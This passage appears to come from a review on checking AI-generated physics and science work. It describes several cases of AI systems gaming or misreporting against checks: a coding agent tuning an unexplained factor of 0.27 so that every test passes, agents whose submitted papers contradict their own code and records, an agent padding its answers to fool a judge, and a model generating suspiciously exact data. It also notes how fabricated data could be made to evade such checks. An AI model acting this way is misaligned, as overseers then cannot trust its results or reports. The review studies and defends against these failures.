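- Up to 0.4 points depend on the model's description of the problem. The model lists the objects, laws and assumptions, and a program measures the overlap with a reference description.
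- Up to 0.4 points depend on how the solution behaves when a program runs it.
- Up to 0.2 points depend on the final answer.

For the second part, the model writes its solution as a rough program, and a small language model translates this into working code. A checker prepared for each problem then runs about seven tests on the code. The tests are built from a library of 147 templates for physical laws. Some check whether a law holds, such as conservation of energy, and some check whether the intermediate values agree with one another. Others change an input and run the code again. In one problem, a ball's speed should grow with the square root of the radius of a curved track, so if the checker makes the radius 10% larger, the speed should rise by 4.9%. Code that prints a memorised number fails this test because its output doesn't change.

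The table shows average scores on PhysReason, where a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

| Training | Qwen 8B | Qwen 4B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.6 | 19.3 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 32.8 | 30.4 | 22.5 |
| Best reward from a language-model judge | 37.1 | 32.6 | 23.0 |
| All three parts | 47.9 | 44.8 | 30.6 |

For the Qwen 8B model, the score fell to 44.0 without the tests of the running code and to 45.3 without the description. Some of the gain came from worked examples that the model studied before reinforcement learning. Without those examples, the full reward reached 37.3, compared with 31.4 for a judge-based reward. The trained model also improved on problems from other sources, scoring 15.2% on olympiad physics, against 6.2% with the answer-only reward, and 56.7% on a mathematics contest, against 46.7%. The difference on the mathematics contest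 is three questions if the contest had the usual 30.

Both this reward and the one in *Physics-R1* give points to wrong answers. Yang and colleagues regard that as an advantage because the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts get the same score. This happened with 29.9% of problems when only the answer counted and with 9.3% when the checker's score was added. In groups where every answer was wrong, 64.1% of attempts still earned points from the checker. The two papers probably reach different conclusions about partial credit because they reward different things. A solution earns points in *Axiomatic World Modeling* by obeying physical relations, and in *Physics-R1* mostly by containing units and fractions. But the two studies used different training data and methods, and nobody has compared the rewards directly.

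The checker still completely rejected 4.9% of the correct solutions that ran and passed 15.8% of the wrong ones. One wrong solution that passed concerned an electrical circuit with resistance R and inductance L. The model's code correctly calculated the range of frequencies to which the circuit responds strongly, but its written answer gave R/(2L) instead of R/L. The checker awarded full marks because it read the code's values and not the formula. Changing the inputs wouldn't have exposed the error, since a wrong constant factor leaves every trend intact. A correct solution about a gas lost almost half its marks because it counted work done on the gas as positive, while the checker used the opposite sign convention.

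The reward for the final answer is meant to catch such errors, and every version in the ablation kept it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a model trained on the physical checks alone, which is the case that matters when nobody knows the answer. The 15.8% rate also covers all of training, so it doesn't show whether the rate rose as training went on. A rise would be the clearest sign that the model was learning to exploit the checker.

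### A correction of 0.27

An agent can also exploit tests without being trained on them. Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, describes supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as it wrote about 2,100 lines of cosmology software over 12 days and 57 sessions in April 2026. The program predicts how strongly galaxies and matter cluster at different scales, and it has nine outputs. The tests compared each output with that of CLASS-PT, an established program that does the same calculation, and the agent had to match it to within about 1%.

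Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent solved ten of them without help, including a grid with the wrong spacing and a matrix stored in the wrong order. In each case a test showed a clear difference, and the agent compared intermediate values with the reference until it found the cause.

Nguyen's observations sped up two more. One was an extra factor of h³, where h is a number near 0.7 that appears in cosmologists' units of distance. It made some results about a third of their correct size, but the agent was comparing the shapes of curves, which a constant factor doesn't change. (The paper's table instead credits the agent alone with this one and lists a wrong coefficient as the second.) A unit check that tracked powers of h could have caught the extra factor.

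The other three needed a physicist's judgement. The first held up the project for 33 sessions. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from the stretching of its light, but the galaxy's own motion also affects the light, so the resulting map is distorted along the line of sight. Six of the nine outputs describe this distorted map, and their errors ranged from 8% to 86%. The agent kept adjusting coefficients, but each change improved one output and made another worse. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern in the positions of galaxies, and later motions blurred it. The agent's design assumed equal blurring in every direction, but in the distorted map it depends on the angle to the line of sight, so no choice of coefficients could have worked.

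Nguyen first asked the agent in general terms to reconsider its design, but the agent defended it and carried on. When Nguyen mentioned the directional blurring, the agent rewrote the calculation in a single session and the errors fell to between 1% and 2%. In its first sessions, the agent had found the part of CLASS-PT that handles this effect, but had chosen the simpler part as its model.

Two outputs were still slightly too far off. The agent multiplied one term by a new number, α, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine errors below 1%. It saved the change as a fix, and every test passed.

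Nguyen asked whether α came from the theory or from CLASS-PT, and the agent confirmed that it came from neither. Setting α to zero pushed errors above 1% in outputs that had seemed fine, which showed that α had been compensating for a fault in the design. One part of the calculation still used equal blurring in every direction. Correcting that took three lines of code and replaced the bad fix after 50 minutes. All nine outputs then passed without any tuned number.

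Multiplying a result by a constant to pass a check is dangerous because it can make other results wrong. For example, suppose a program ignores how the size of a pendulum's swing affects its period and multiplies the period by 1.073 instead. The result will be almost exactly right for a swing of 60 degrees to each side, so a test at that angle will pass, but the period for small swings will be about 7% too long.

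### Which supervision practices helped?

The rule against unexplained corrections had been in force from the start, but the agent didn't apply it to α because it treated α as a free parameter within an existing formula. The rule didn't prevent the mistake, but it gave Nguyen a reason to reject a result that passed every test.

The tests didn't expose 0.27, even though they used several sets of cosmological parameters, which is a sensible defence against a number tuned to one set. Nguyen says that 0.27 would give wrong predictions for any other set, and the paper doesn't explain why the tests missed it. Nguyen's question and the trial with α at zero exposed it. Nguyen recommends automating the trial, so that a program sets each tuned number to an extreme value and reruns the tests before it accepts a change.

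The agent started each session with no memory of the last, so it kept a shared log. The log stopped the agent from solving the same problem twice, but it didn't reveal the 33 wasted sessions, because each entry described a new and reasonable adjustment. Nguyen now asks for human review after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have brought in the physicist around session 30.

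This is one project, and Nguyen both supervised it and classified the problems, partly from memory. Other ways of counting the problems give 13 or 14. Nguyen concludes that the supervision mattered more than the model's ability, but evidence from a single agent can't show that, and newer models might produce the question about α unprompted.

### Agents that mark their own work

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Into the Unknown* that agents are often too easily satisfied with their own checks. Scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 with these conditions in their instructions, but none of the 135 submissions met every condition. Of these, 114 failed on integrity, most often because the submitted paper didn't match its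 code or reported numbers that contradicted the records.

The researchers read the working records of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a checker to confirm that every run had finished, using the list of runs from the same program. That list omitted the four missing runs, so the checker reported 41 of 41 complete, and the agent kept relying on this result in later reviews. Using the original plan for the list would have revealed the gap.

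The stronger agents did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity conditions on 11 of its 15 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and six of the other agents on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader and may have favoured its own work.

### Data that fit a law too exactly

A very small residual can itself be a warning. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) asked a GPT-5.2 model to write a program that generates measurements of a short circuit, and compared the output with measurements from a real experiment. Each row lists a voltage, a current and a resistance, and by Ohm's law the resistance should equal the voltage divided by the current. The typical difference between the two was 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data and about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms in the experiment, roughly a hundred trillion times larger.

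An ordinary check would pass the generated data and might flag the real measurements if its tolerance were too tight. The model's program had calculated each resistance by dividing the voltage by the current, so the check repeated the same division and found only the computer's rounding error. A check could flag such data by setting a lower limit on the discrepancy as well as an upper one.

The flag would show only that someone calculated the resistance column, which an honest researcher might do in a spreadsheet from measured voltages and currents. Kimuya and colleagues therefore looked at other features. When they gave the model the full experimental procedure, all its voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, so the data missed the range in which the circuit's diodes matter. The data also contained far too many extreme values. The first program had added random noise of equal strength at all frequencies,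 whereas noise from a real sensor is usually stronger at low frequencies.

A few datasets from one model don't establish Kimuya and colleagues' conclusion that language models can't generate valid data for experiments unlike those in their training. A model that knew about these tests could add separate noise to each column, so checking for an exact fit may expose careless fabrication but not a deliberate attempt to pass. Records from the instrument itself would be harder to fake.

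### Keeping a check useful

One defence is to keep some checks out of training. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) points out that developers usually measure a checker's accuracy on outputs that nobody optimised to pass it, which overstates its value as a reward. It recommends scoring outputs twice, once with the checker used in training and once with others that the model never trained against. This worked in the experiment with GPT-4o mini, where only the separate panel revealed that the gains were partly false. DualityCert also uses a withheld test. The second check must be able to catch errors that the first one misses. A symmetry check adds little after training on a unit check if most of the remaining errors are wrong constants. If developers repeatedly choose the model that does best on the withheld check, they are optimising for that check too.

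Developers can also attack a check before they use it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes auditing a checker before training starts for exploitable weaknesses, such as a score that rises when the model pads its answer. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tested whether its checker could distinguish harmless changes to correct action sequences from changes that made them wrong. Developers still needed to watch the training, because an agent learned to fool an early version of the checker by filling its answers with increasingly complex code, which confused the language model that judged them. Adding a style check stopped this. A program that adds up momenta can't be confused in this way, but the part that reads the numbers from a model's text might be. Good attacks on a physical check include a simulation in which nothing moves and a collision in which the bodies pass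 through each other.

The number of attempts is also worth recording. In the example with 1,000 problems, an answer that passes on the first attempt has a 7% chance of being wrong. An answer that passes only after an earlier one was flagged has a 79% chance, because only the hard problems need a second attempt. An overseer who sees only "pass" can't tell these two cases apart. The system that runs the check should keep the count, since an agent that can run it privately may report only the last result.
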